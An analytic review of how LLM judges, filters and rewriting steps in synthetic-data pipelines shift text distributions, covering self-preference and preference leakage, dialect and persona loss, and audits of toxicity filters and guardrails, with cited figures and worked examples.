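In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) left judges almost no room for taste. Each judge checked whether an output met a single criterion that a program could also check, such as containing no commas or passing a unit test. The paper measures self-preference by dividing the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failing outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

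On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but few were clearly above 1. On programming, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the unit tests correctly, so its ratio compares small error rates and makes the problem look worse than it is.

A strong model's mistakes may be subtler than a weak model's. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group. Difficulty therefore explains part of the effect, and for some judges most of it.

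Studies disagree on whether judge models show less self-preference when they reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning substantially reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with their control in place, and Qwen models sometimes became more biased. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

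### How much familiarity explains

Pombal and colleagues also tested the role of perplexity directly, using the nine judges with open weights. They sorted all outputs into quarters by their perplexity under the judge and recomputed the ratio in each. If familiarity explained everything, judges would treat their own and other outputs nearly the same within each quarter, giving a ratio close to 1. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming, but only 1.03 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations.

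A quarter covers a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own outputs may be more predictable than others even within it. The test does show that a coarse adjustment for perplexity is not enough. Self-recognition separated the programming cases better, with a ratio of 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own outputs that it did not recognise. But recognition may depend on familiarity, since a model could identify the texts it finds most predictable as its own.

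*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) measured preferences between model families, with no judge assessing its own outputs. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families made 9,312 judgments comparing answers to 194 prompts. If bias is measured as how much more a judge supports its own family than other families, Qwen judges appear biased by 16 points and Yi judges by none, mostly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

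The better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, so the gap was about 7.6 points in both cases. Across the four families, it ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. Controlling for quality with human verdicts did not reduce the effect, although the human raters agreed with each other only moderately.

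Familiarity statistically accounted for much of this gap. Average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added this measure of predictability to their regression, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The advantage in odds shrank from 35% to 12% but remained statistically significant. They don't treat the 61% as the share of the gap caused by familiarity, because some shared feature could make an answer both more predictable and better by the judge's standards.

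The 6.7-point gap may also be an underestimate. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs, and the analysis counts every reversed pair as a tie. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the gap was 21.1 points, though this is a selected group in which some judges appear much more often than others.

Even the smaller figure, an average of 55.1% support for answers from the judge's own family, would have some effect on a filter. Suppose a judge compares drafts in random pairs and picks a default letter over an equally good dialect letter 55% of the time. If 30% of the drafts are in dialect, 9% of the pairs contain two dialect letters and 42% contain one of each kind. Dialect's share among the winners is then 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.45, or 27.9%, a small loss that compounds over several stages.

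Perplexity only partly explains why a judge model may score an unusual voice lower. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge model compared correct and incorrect answers in different languages. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity explained roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. With the difference in perplexity held constant, the judge still tended to prefer English over Chinese. A judge could also score dialect lower if it associates standard language with quality.

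A stronger counterexample comes from retrieval models, which score passages by their relevance to a search query. These models tend to favour passages written by language models, and earlier work attributed this to the passages' low perplexity. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) measured perplexity with the retrievers themselves and found that the retrievers scored the more predictable passage higher no more often than chance. Retrievers are not judges, but this result shows that models can favour machine-written text for reasons other than familiarity.

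Labels can also change scores, and familiarity cannot explain that because the text stays the same. In one set of ratings from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave their own work an average of 5.16 when it was correctly labelled as theirs and 4.60 when it was falsely labelled as another model's. They gave other models' work an average of 5.09 when it was falsely labelled as their own and 4.52 when it was correctly labelled. The "self" label raised the average by more than half a point, while actual authorship raised it by less than a tenth of a point. Another experiment in the paper used material that models had selected but not written. Each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar, yet self-preference was not significant after controls for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges.

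This is good evidence that δ can be positive when a judge has information, correct or not, about who wrote a text. It is weaker evidence against γ, since pipelines usually show the judge unlabelled drafts whose wording differs. Familiarity bias looks real in the open models where researchers could measure it, but the size of its causal effect is unknown. Awuni and colleagues point out that the direct test would vary how predictable a text is while holding its quality fixed.

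### Preference leakage

A model can also acquire a judge's preferences through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use that term for the inflated scores a judge gives a model trained on data from the judge itself or a related generator. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two small base models on the answers. The generators then judged the resulting "student" models against each other.

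Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of generator i, and let A_i be the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The preference leakage score is

½ · [ (WR(i, i) − A_i)/A_i + (WR(j, j) − A_j)/A_j ].

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 62% and the other student 38%, the score is 24%. That is close to the average of 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini with a Mistral 7B student. The score fell as the relation between generator and judge became more distant:

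| Relation between generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

For GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero with both students, meaning the two judges largely agreed about them. This would also happen if the judges shared a leaning. Because the score can only detect differences between two judges' preferences, it would miss a preference that all current models share, such as one for a certain polished tone.

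Much of the leakage appears to come from style. The judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change reduced the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

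The score also depends on how the data enters training. It was 5.2% when the generators only chose between pairs of answers for preference training. When they wrote the answers, the score rose with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, with no clear safe threshold. A developer who uses the same model to write the data and evaluate the trained model will therefore tend to overestimate the benefit.

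### How much depends on the choice of judge

Self-preference persists in models from 2026, but its strength varies widely. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The gap was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

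Comparing how different judges rank the same answer controls for its quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall, so that figure overstates its bias. It placed its own answers 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did. The Qwen models' answers usually came last, but each Qwen model still ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

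About an eighth of the 1.22 comes from the ranking itself, because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes the other seven down, which lowers the outside ranks used in the comparison. The rest persisted under several changes to the experiment. The gap was 1.26 without a list of scoring criteria, and it fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, when Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each answer. Physicians had not finished their own review of the answers, so the experiment does not show whether a judge was too generous to itself or the others were too harsh.

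Some judges are stricter with their own outputs than with those of other models. On HealthBench, where the reference was a majority vote of five judges, Pombal and colleagues found that two Llama 4 models wrongly passed their own failures less often than those of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100. In tests on IFEval, open models showed much more self-preference when choosing between two outputs than when scoring each output separately.

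Author labels can also raise one judge's ratings and lower another's. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), an Anthropic judge rated texts 0.279 higher on average when the label named a rival company's model, while a Google judge rated them 0.175 lower. The effect also varied between documents, and the Anthropic judge rated one text about chess 0.77 higher.

Judges also disagree about ordinary features of a text. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared four open judge models with researchers on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. When an answer's lead over its rival in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, its estimated chance of winning fell by 3.5 points with the researchers, 2.1 points with Llama and 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained specifically to judge. The effects for Gemma and Qwen were not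 significant. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork hardly did. All four models did share a bias toward answers with a wider range of sources, which they rewarded more than the researchers did.

Such differences can change which texts a filter keeps. Awuni and colleagues compared panels in which one judge came from the same model family as a candidate with a balanced panel of all four families, and the winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Replacing a judge from the generator's family with one from another family changes p_J in the formula. The data may then move toward text familiar to the new judge, though a letter in dialect could be unfamiliar to both judges.

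## What quality, realism, coherence and safety filters remove

Even a judge with no familiarity bias can make unusual text rarer, because typical text may more easily pass the question it is given, such as "does this look real?" or "could one person have all these traits?". Filters discard anywhere from a few per cent to about half of the material.

### Quality scores

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. A 3.8-billion-parameter judge model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline kept pairs that scored at least 4. A score of 1 means the answer is irrelevant or off-topic, and a 5 means it addresses the query without extraneous, vague or repetitive content. The judge also caught badly filled-in templates and answers with no basis in the source document. The scale suits questions and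 answers, but the ferry mechanic's letter would probably lose points for extraneous content.

Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models with and without this filter, on data from a small and a large collection of documents:

| Test | Small collection, unfiltered | Small collection, filtered | Large collection, unfiltered | Large collection, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval (accuracy) | 30.1% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 33.0% |
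| MixEval, hard questions (accuracy) | 20.2% | 19.2% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| MT-Bench-101 (score out of 10) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The filter made little difference on MixEval, which has reference answers, but it raised the score on MT-Bench-101, where a language model grades open-ended answers without a reference. A language model also judged head-to-head comparisons, in which the filtered model beat the unfiltered one 61.4% of the time with the large collection but only 46.5% with the small one. The higher scores could mean that the filter made the answers more useful, or that the judge that filtered the data and the models that graded the results favor similar answers.

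Some pipelines filter on perplexity directly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the typical stages of data curation and describes it as using a reference model to discard "incoherent or off-distribution text". A threshold on perplexity alone cannot separate incoherent text from text that is only off-distribution, because garbled text and a well-written letter in dialect can both have high perplexity. This kind of filter favors predictable text by design, so better judging would not remove that preference.

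Checking for correctness can also leave too many easy examples, as in Sheen and Zhou's analysis. To counter this, *FaithLens* (2025), which presents a model that detects unsupported claims, groups similar examples into clusters and uses these to preserve variety.

Quality filters do not always favour the output of a single model. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) passed human and synthetic social-media comments through standard filters for pretraining data. The filters kept the largest shares of the human comments and of the most varied synthetic set, which came from several models prompted about different aspects of a post. But they also favoured structured, knowledge-rich text over ordinary social talk, and the models' comments contained more such text than the human ones did. A filter can therefore favour variety in one respect while moving the data toward an encyclopaedic style.

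### Realism tests

A realism filter checks whether a text could be genuine. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a pipeline that teaches AI agents to delegate subtasks while granting access only to the files and tools each subtask needs. The GLM-5.2 model produced 4,413 trajectories, or step-by-step records of an agent's work, and also judged them in a separate role. A trajectory passed only if the judge found that the agent had completed the task, respected the access limits, actually used the skill in question and worked naturally.

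The pipeline kept 2,871 trajectories and rejected 1,542, or 35%. The judge flagged 895 for incorrect or incomplete results, 431 for not really using the skill, 385 for being "unnatural or meta-level" and 129 for breaking the access rules. These counts overlap because some trajectories failed several checks. The other three reasons can account for at most 1,455 of the rejections, so at least 87 trajectories were rejected only for being unnatural or meta-level.

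This check is probably justified, because the agent worked from a step-by-step procedure that the pipeline later removed from the training data. An agent that mentioned the procedure would teach the trained model to refer to something it never sees. But "unnatural" is broad and could also cover an odd but valid way of solving a task. On a random sample of 100 trajectories, another model, GPT-6 Sol, agreed with 91% of the judge's overall decisions. If both models passed 65% of trajectories, they would agree on about 55% by chance, so the verdicts do not depend much on which of these models is the judge. Both models could still apply the same narrow standard of what is natural.

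Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, proposed a measure of realism called the indistinguishability rate. They place one synthetic item among three real ones and ask a strong model, such as GPT-4o, to pick out the synthetic item as the one of lower quality. The rate is the share of trials in which the model fails. Random guessing gives 75%, but some of the datasets they tested scored well above that.

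Their explanation is that real data include uncommon items. If a generator produces only the most common patterns, its output looks ordinary, so the judge mistakes an uncommon real item for the synthetic one.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 20% of real items are unusual, and that the judge always picks an unusual item if it sees one, choosing at random if there are several. The judge then picks a typical synthetic item only if all three real items are typical too, and even then only one time in four:

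0.8³ / 4 = 12.8%.

The judge therefore misses the typical item 87.2% of the time. It misses an unusual synthetic item only 26.2% of the time, because it picks that item with probability (1 − 0.8⁴)/(4 × 0.2), or 73.8%.

Suppose a generator matches the real data perfectly, including the 20% of unusual items. Its indistinguishability rate is 0.8 × 87.2% + 0.2 × 26.2% = 75%. Any judge would give the same rate, because if synthetic and real items come from the same distribution and appear in random order, the judge will pick the synthetic one a quarter of the time. A rate reliably above 75% is evidence that the synthetic data differ from the real data, even though the score looks excellent.

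Zhu and colleagues used the test only to measure datasets. If a pipeline used it as a filter and discarded every item that the judge picked, the perfect generator's share of unusual items would fall from 20% to 7%.

They did not test their explanation directly, but it fits another of their results. When Llama 3.1 70B Instruct generated 500 newsgroup messages, it covered only 14 of the 20 newsgroups, while the base model covered 19. The instruct model had the higher indistinguishability rate on nearly every task. One exception was a coding task where the base model copied phrases from the real examples in its prompt, so copying can also raise the rate.

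Human readers, by contrast, sometimes distrust typical text. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), people judged whether a person or an AI system had written a description of a fictional user. Participants often treated stereotypes as a sign of AI, and some wrongly rejected human-written descriptions for that reason. But they also found some descriptions less believable because familiar traits were missing. These observations come from participants' comments, so they do not show which tendency was stronger. They suggest that a realism test favours typical items only if the judge expects fakes to look strange. A judge told to treat stereotypes as suspicious might favour unusual text instead.

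Researchers can also leave the filter's bias in place and compensate for it with real data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested this in medical imaging. A filter dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the synthetic images and favored those closest to real ones. The researchers then chose real images far from the common patterns, to keep rare findings in the training set. This approach requires rare real examples, which developers of synthetic documents often lack.

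### Coherence checks on people and values

A coherence filter checks whether the parts of a text, or the traits of a character, fit together. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generated conversations between an AI agent and simulated users, each with an occupation, a personality type, a level of technical skill and a field of knowledge. Its coherence check removed 12% of the combinations of these attributes, using compatibility rules rather than a model's overall impression. One rule prevents a non-technical user from having an occupation closely tied to technology.

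The rule addresses a real problem, which Lv and colleagues illustrate with a supposedly non-technical user who speaks in expert jargon and behaves inconsistently within one conversation. But because the rule is based on labels, it also removes non-technical employees of technology companies, who are common in reality.

The same pipeline rejected 8% of the starting queries as too simple, 7% of sessions because the simulated user started doing the assistant's work, and 4% for loops or other repetitive exchanges. Lv and colleagues estimate that about 74% of the material passed all the filters.

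To catch users who act like assistants, the pipeline flags user messages longer than 1,500 characters, then checks them for pasted code to avoid false alarms. It rejects 7% of sessions this way, but that figure alone does not show how many of them contained the fault, because real users sometimes send long messages too. Although 99.2% of real users' follow-up messages are under the limit, each session contains many messages. If message lengths were independent, about 6% of real sessions with eight follow-ups would include at least one over the limit (1 − 0.992⁸). The true figure is probably lower, because long messages tend to come from the same people and the code check clears some of them. Raising the limit to 2,000 characters cut the share of flagged sessions to 3%, and lowering it to 1,000 raised it to 12%.

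Other pipelines leave the decision to a model. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a project that evaluates the safety of AI companions, a reviewer model decides whether a set of attributes "can coherently describe the same person in the real world". The instructions cover both internal consistency and real-world plausibility. A pacifist who designs missiles is implausible but logically possible, so the model's decision may depend on which criterion it gives more weight.

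*Behavioral Coherence* (2025), which had models simulate people answering a questionnaire on abortion stigma, went further and limited combinations of traits that the researchers knew to be possible. They first excluded combinations they considered impossible, such as a person aged 15 to 18 whose abortion was at least five years ago, although an 18-year-old could have had one at 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed the edge cases, and the researchers used its review to cap some rare combinations. Among personas aged 15 to 18, they allowed at most seven with some college education, two with two or more previous births, and one with two or more previous abortions. They acknowledge that population statistics for such combinations are limited, so they had little evidence to check the caps against. The caps may be about right, but they depend partly on a model's judgment of how rare such people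 are.

A narrower definition of incoherence avoids much of this loss. For *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), human annotators removed only contradictory profiles, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept unusual ones that do occur in real life, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, to make the set as diverse as possible.

A coherence filter may not be able to tell an unusual person from an error by traits alone. Suppose 4% of the drafted personas have rare but genuine combinations of traits, and another 4% contain mistakes that look equally unlikely. A judge that relies only on rarity must reject both groups or keep both. A full letter provides more evidence, because the writer can explain how a pacifist came to design missiles. Checking finished documents might therefore cause fewer false rejections than checking lists of attributes, although it takes more compute.

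The closest measurements concern models that generate text rather than filters. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that models were on average 9.7% less steerable toward personas with unexpected combinations of traits than toward those with expected ones, and the gap was largest for political personas. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reported that a model often reduced personas with conflicting views, such as a social liberal who supports military spending, to one consistent set of opinions. The researchers suggest both that training for consistency may have penalised genuine contradictions and that the training data contained too many ideologically uniform people, but they did not separate the two causes.

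These results make it plausible that a judge model would mistake mixed views for errors, but they do not show how often this would happen. A direct test would compare how often the judge rejects the profiles of real survey respondents with how often it rejects copies in which the answers have been shuffled between people. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Without one, we cannot judge a filter's accuracy from a figure such as the 12% in PersonaForge, which measures only how strict the filter is.

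### Two audits of filters on human text

Researchers have studied the side effects of safety and quality filters more closely, although mostly on human-written text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find documents in African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, in 12 collections of pretraining text.

Their counts show the effect of an older filter, the list of banned words used to build C4, a large web dataset. The list reduced the dataset from 395 million to 365 million documents, a loss of about 8%. Documents that the classifier labelled as African American Language fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. The filter therefore multiplied the odds of a document having that label by about 0.68, close to the factor of two thirds in the earlier example of an invented dialect.

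The audit then tested 16 model-based filters that assess a text's language, toxicity or quality. On documents from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered web text, 13 of the 16 gave lower scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English, the researchers' term for the variety common on sites such as Wikipedia. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text. The audit compared average scores, so it shows which variety each filter scored higher but not what share of documents the filter would drop at its usual threshold.

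Deas and colleagues also compared how 16 filters treated different sources of African American Language. Eleven were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than tweets or hip-hop lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. A filter's treatment of a dialect therefore depends partly on the genre of the text.

The audit's main weakness is its classifier. When native speakers checked a sample of its results in C4, they found features of African American Language in only 31% of the texts it had given a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The comparison of filters used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, so some of the low scores may have been deserved. Those texts were also about a third shorter than the mainstream ones. The 13 out of 16 result is good evidence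 that filters penalise documents of this kind, but weaker evidence that dialect itself is the cause.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audited four filters for pretraining data and three guardrails, which are models that check text for harm while an AI system is in use. The filters were a list of slurs, a list of sexual words and two toxicity classifiers. The audit looked at mentions of particular groups in sentences from English-language web pages.

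The three guardrails and the sexual-word list all flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
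| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The slur list instead flagged more cisgender mentions (5.7%) than transgender ones (3.5%), because it contains no words aimed at transgender people. The largest gap was for Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned them, compared with 26.2% for other regions combined, but one of the toxicity classifiers flagged only 0.4% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans.

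Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates on ordinary web text would be much lower, and the gaps between groups might differ. The sentences about each group may also differ in content. For example, if web pages mention women more often in sexual advertising, a filter that treated otherwise identical sentences about men and women the same way would still flag sentences about women more often.

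Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and weighed the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the content a filter had flagged and 91.3% of the content a guardrail had flagged. Their reasons for keeping sentences included practical information (76 sentences), political viewpoints (54) and first-person testimony (16). One of the toxicity classifiers had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts.

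The 88.5% figure describes the sampled sentences and can't be taken as the error rate for everything these filters remove. The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which probably left out many clear cases. The two readers gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Readers from the affected groups might have decided differently. The finding that careful readers would keep much of the flagged text seems solid, but the exact share is uncertain.

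Newer models still have some of the problems of word lists. MD-Judge's and Qwen3Guard's verdicts agreed moderately with the sexual-word list (kappa of about 0.5), and Llama Guard's agreed less (0.25).

Some of this should carry over to synthetic data. A classifier whose only input is the text will give a sentence the same score whether a person or a model wrote it, so if the words "drag queen" raise the harm score of a web page, they will raise that of a generated story too. But the rates could be quite different. Generators rarely produce slurs or pornography unless a prompt calls for them, so a larger share of what a safety filter removes from synthetic data could be harmless. However, a generator's imitation of dialect may contain fewer of the features that the filters penalise. The judges in synthetic-data pipelines also usually receive a whole document and written criteria, which can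 help them distinguish a quoted insult from an attack. Measuring these differences would require audits of synthetic documents.

### When the same tool filters and grades

A bias in a safety filter is hard to notice if the same filter also evaluates the trained model. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes this problem in a review of 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. This free tool from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, scores short texts for toxicity and is due to close at the end of December 2026. Researchers used it to filter pretraining data in 29 of the papers and to evaluate language models in 61. They also used its scores as labels for training other toxicity classifiers, then tested some of those classifiers against Perspective.

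Perspective's errors could affect filtering, training and evaluation. In an early evaluation, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it disproportionately flags African American English, LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. If a developer filters training data with Perspective, the model sees less of this text and may produce less of it. When Perspective then scores the model's output, the model can look safer because this text is missing. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the evaluation hides the filter's mistakes and gives the model a better score because of them.

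Part of Hartmann and colleagues' argument follows from the covariance identity, since filtered data never score lower on average than unfiltered data under the filter's own rule. They base their wider claim, that errors grow as they pass through the field, on their literature review and qualitative evidence. They did not measure how much any model changed as a result.

Relying on one tool also made results unstable, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. According to earlier work that Hartmann and colleagues cite, rescoring the widely used benchmark RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models. A synthetic-data pipeline has the same weakness if its judge is a commercial model that the provider can update at any time. The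 filter may start to remove different texts even though its prompt and threshold stay the same.

### What filtering gains

Unfiltered synthetic data can be very poor. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates user requests paired with calls to software tools. Before its judges and filters were tightened, roughly 20% to 50% of the raw outputs at individual stages were unusable. The pipeline was meant to increase variety, but the paper still ranks filtering as one of its two most important parts. A request that does not match its tool call adds variety to a dataset but teaches the model the wrong behaviour.

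Selection also helped in the delegation experiments of *From Procedures to Permissions*. Training on the verified trajectories raised the task completion rate of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 45.0% to 56.6%. This gain came from the whole method, but performance fell when the researchers replaced verification with random filtering. About a fifth of the original trajectories had incorrect or incomplete results that a filter could remove. The gain can be much larger for a task with checkable answers, as in Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment.

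Whether a quality filter helps can depend on the trained model's task. *SPARQ* (2025) compared different ways of selecting subsets from one set of synthetic mathematics problems. Selecting only for quality gave better results on problems like those in the training data, while selecting only for diversity, meaning a wide spread of skills, gave better results on unfamiliar problems. Choosing a diverse range of skills first and then high-quality problems within each skill worked about as well on unfamiliar problems as selecting for diversity alone.

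## What one round of model rewriting changes

A filter can only choose among drafts, but a rewriting step puts new text in their place. Suppose the rewriter turns draft x into text y with probability r(y | x, c), where c is its instruction. Summing over all drafts x, the rewritten dataset follows

q(y) = Σ p(x) · r(y | x, c).

With rewriting, the generator's distribution p determines only the drafts. The rewriter produces the text y, and it tends to use its own defaults wherever the draft and the instruction leave a choice open.

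Rewriting can change a dataset in ways that filtering cannot. A rewriter can produce texts that the generator would never write, and it can multiply a text's share of the dataset by more than 1/E[a], the cap for a filter whose average acceptance rate is E[a]. A filter can also change how common a trait is only if some texts have it and others don't. If all 1,000 letters are in dialect, dialect stays at 100% whichever letters the filter rejects. But a rewriter that keeps the voice of 60% of the letters, and gives the rest a default voice that is in dialect 1% of the time, lowers the share to 60.4%. There are still 1,000 letters, so the change doesn't show up in document counts.

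For a feature that varies by degree, let m be the rewriter's default value and λ the fraction of a draft's distance from m that survives. The rewritten value is

y = m + λ(x − m) + e,

where e is the rewriter's own random variation, with mean 0 and variance v. If the drafts have variance V, the rewritten texts have variance λ²V + v. Take drafts with mean 2 and variance 1, a default of 0 and λ = 0.5. The mean falls to 1 whatever v is. With v = 0.25 the variance halves, but with v = 0.75 it stays at 1, so the data have moved halfway to the default with no loss of variety. Three quarters of that variety would then come from the rewriter.

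An instruction can also add variety that the drafts lack. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites user prompts in the styles of invented personas. It measures variety as the average distance between prompts in an embedding built to capture style. Rewriting raised this distance from 0.274 to 0.744 for one synthetic set and from 0.567 to 0.801 for another, but lowered it from 0.857 to 0.737 for messages from real users. The three sets' scores were much closer together after rewriting, which suggests that the final variety depended more on the rewriter and its personas than on the original prompts. One drawback was that giving the rewriter more information about style moved the text further from the original prompt.

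### Correcting, polishing and writing afresh

How much the rewriter's defaults matter depends on what the task leaves open.

A model has little choice about what to write when it corrects an error. If the ferry mechanic's letter says that the AI system called his engine sound, but the target requires the system to disagree, the new sentence must say that it disagreed. Much of the benefit that Wang and colleagues first saw from their rewriting step came from corrections like this.

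Polishing keeps the content but lets the rewriter change the wording, including the mechanic's dialect. Writing afresh takes only ideas from the draft, so the rewriter also chooses the examples, the structure and perhaps the argument. Requests to expand or complete a text give it nearly as much freedom. Developers can use that freedom deliberately, for instance by having a model rewrite answers to fit a constitution, a written statement of the values they want the model to have. But an instruction to critique a document and write a better version permits all three kinds of change, and the rewriter decides how far to go.

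### What polishing does to human writing

The most careful measurements start from human text, where the original voices are real and varied. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, took 1,000 computer science abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT's release. Three models rewrote them under neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or fix its grammar. The researchers gave every text a score for the complexity of its writing and compared the variance of the scores before and after:

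| Model | Abstracts, rephrase | Abstracts, fix grammar | Stories, rephrase | Stories, fix grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

All eleven falls except Gemini's 16% were statistically significant. Llama's 23% rise narrowly missed significance on the same test, but its bootstrap interval excluded zero change, so even a request to fix grammar can sometimes make texts differ more. These are old models, and complexity is only one aspect of style.

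In a second experiment, Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from their original texts, then applied them to rewritten versions. For age group, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.351 to 0.260. Random guessing would give 0.244, so about 85% of the signal above chance disappeared. For gender, political affiliation, personality, empathy and moral values, between 36% and 52% disappeared. The new errors leaned toward older, male and Democratic authors, which fits a pull toward one kind of voice better than a random loss of detail. But the classifiers were trained on unedited writing, so they may just have associated formal prose with age.

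More recent models show the same pull. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives, including oral histories and Reddit posts. Each model rewrote every narrative three times, under different instructions: to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. Van Nuenen compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style.

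Under the first instruction, all three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of texts with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%. The size of a shift is given here as Cohen's d, the change divided by a standard deviation, for which 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Averaged over the markers and ignoring direction, the shifts were:

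| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, preserving voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

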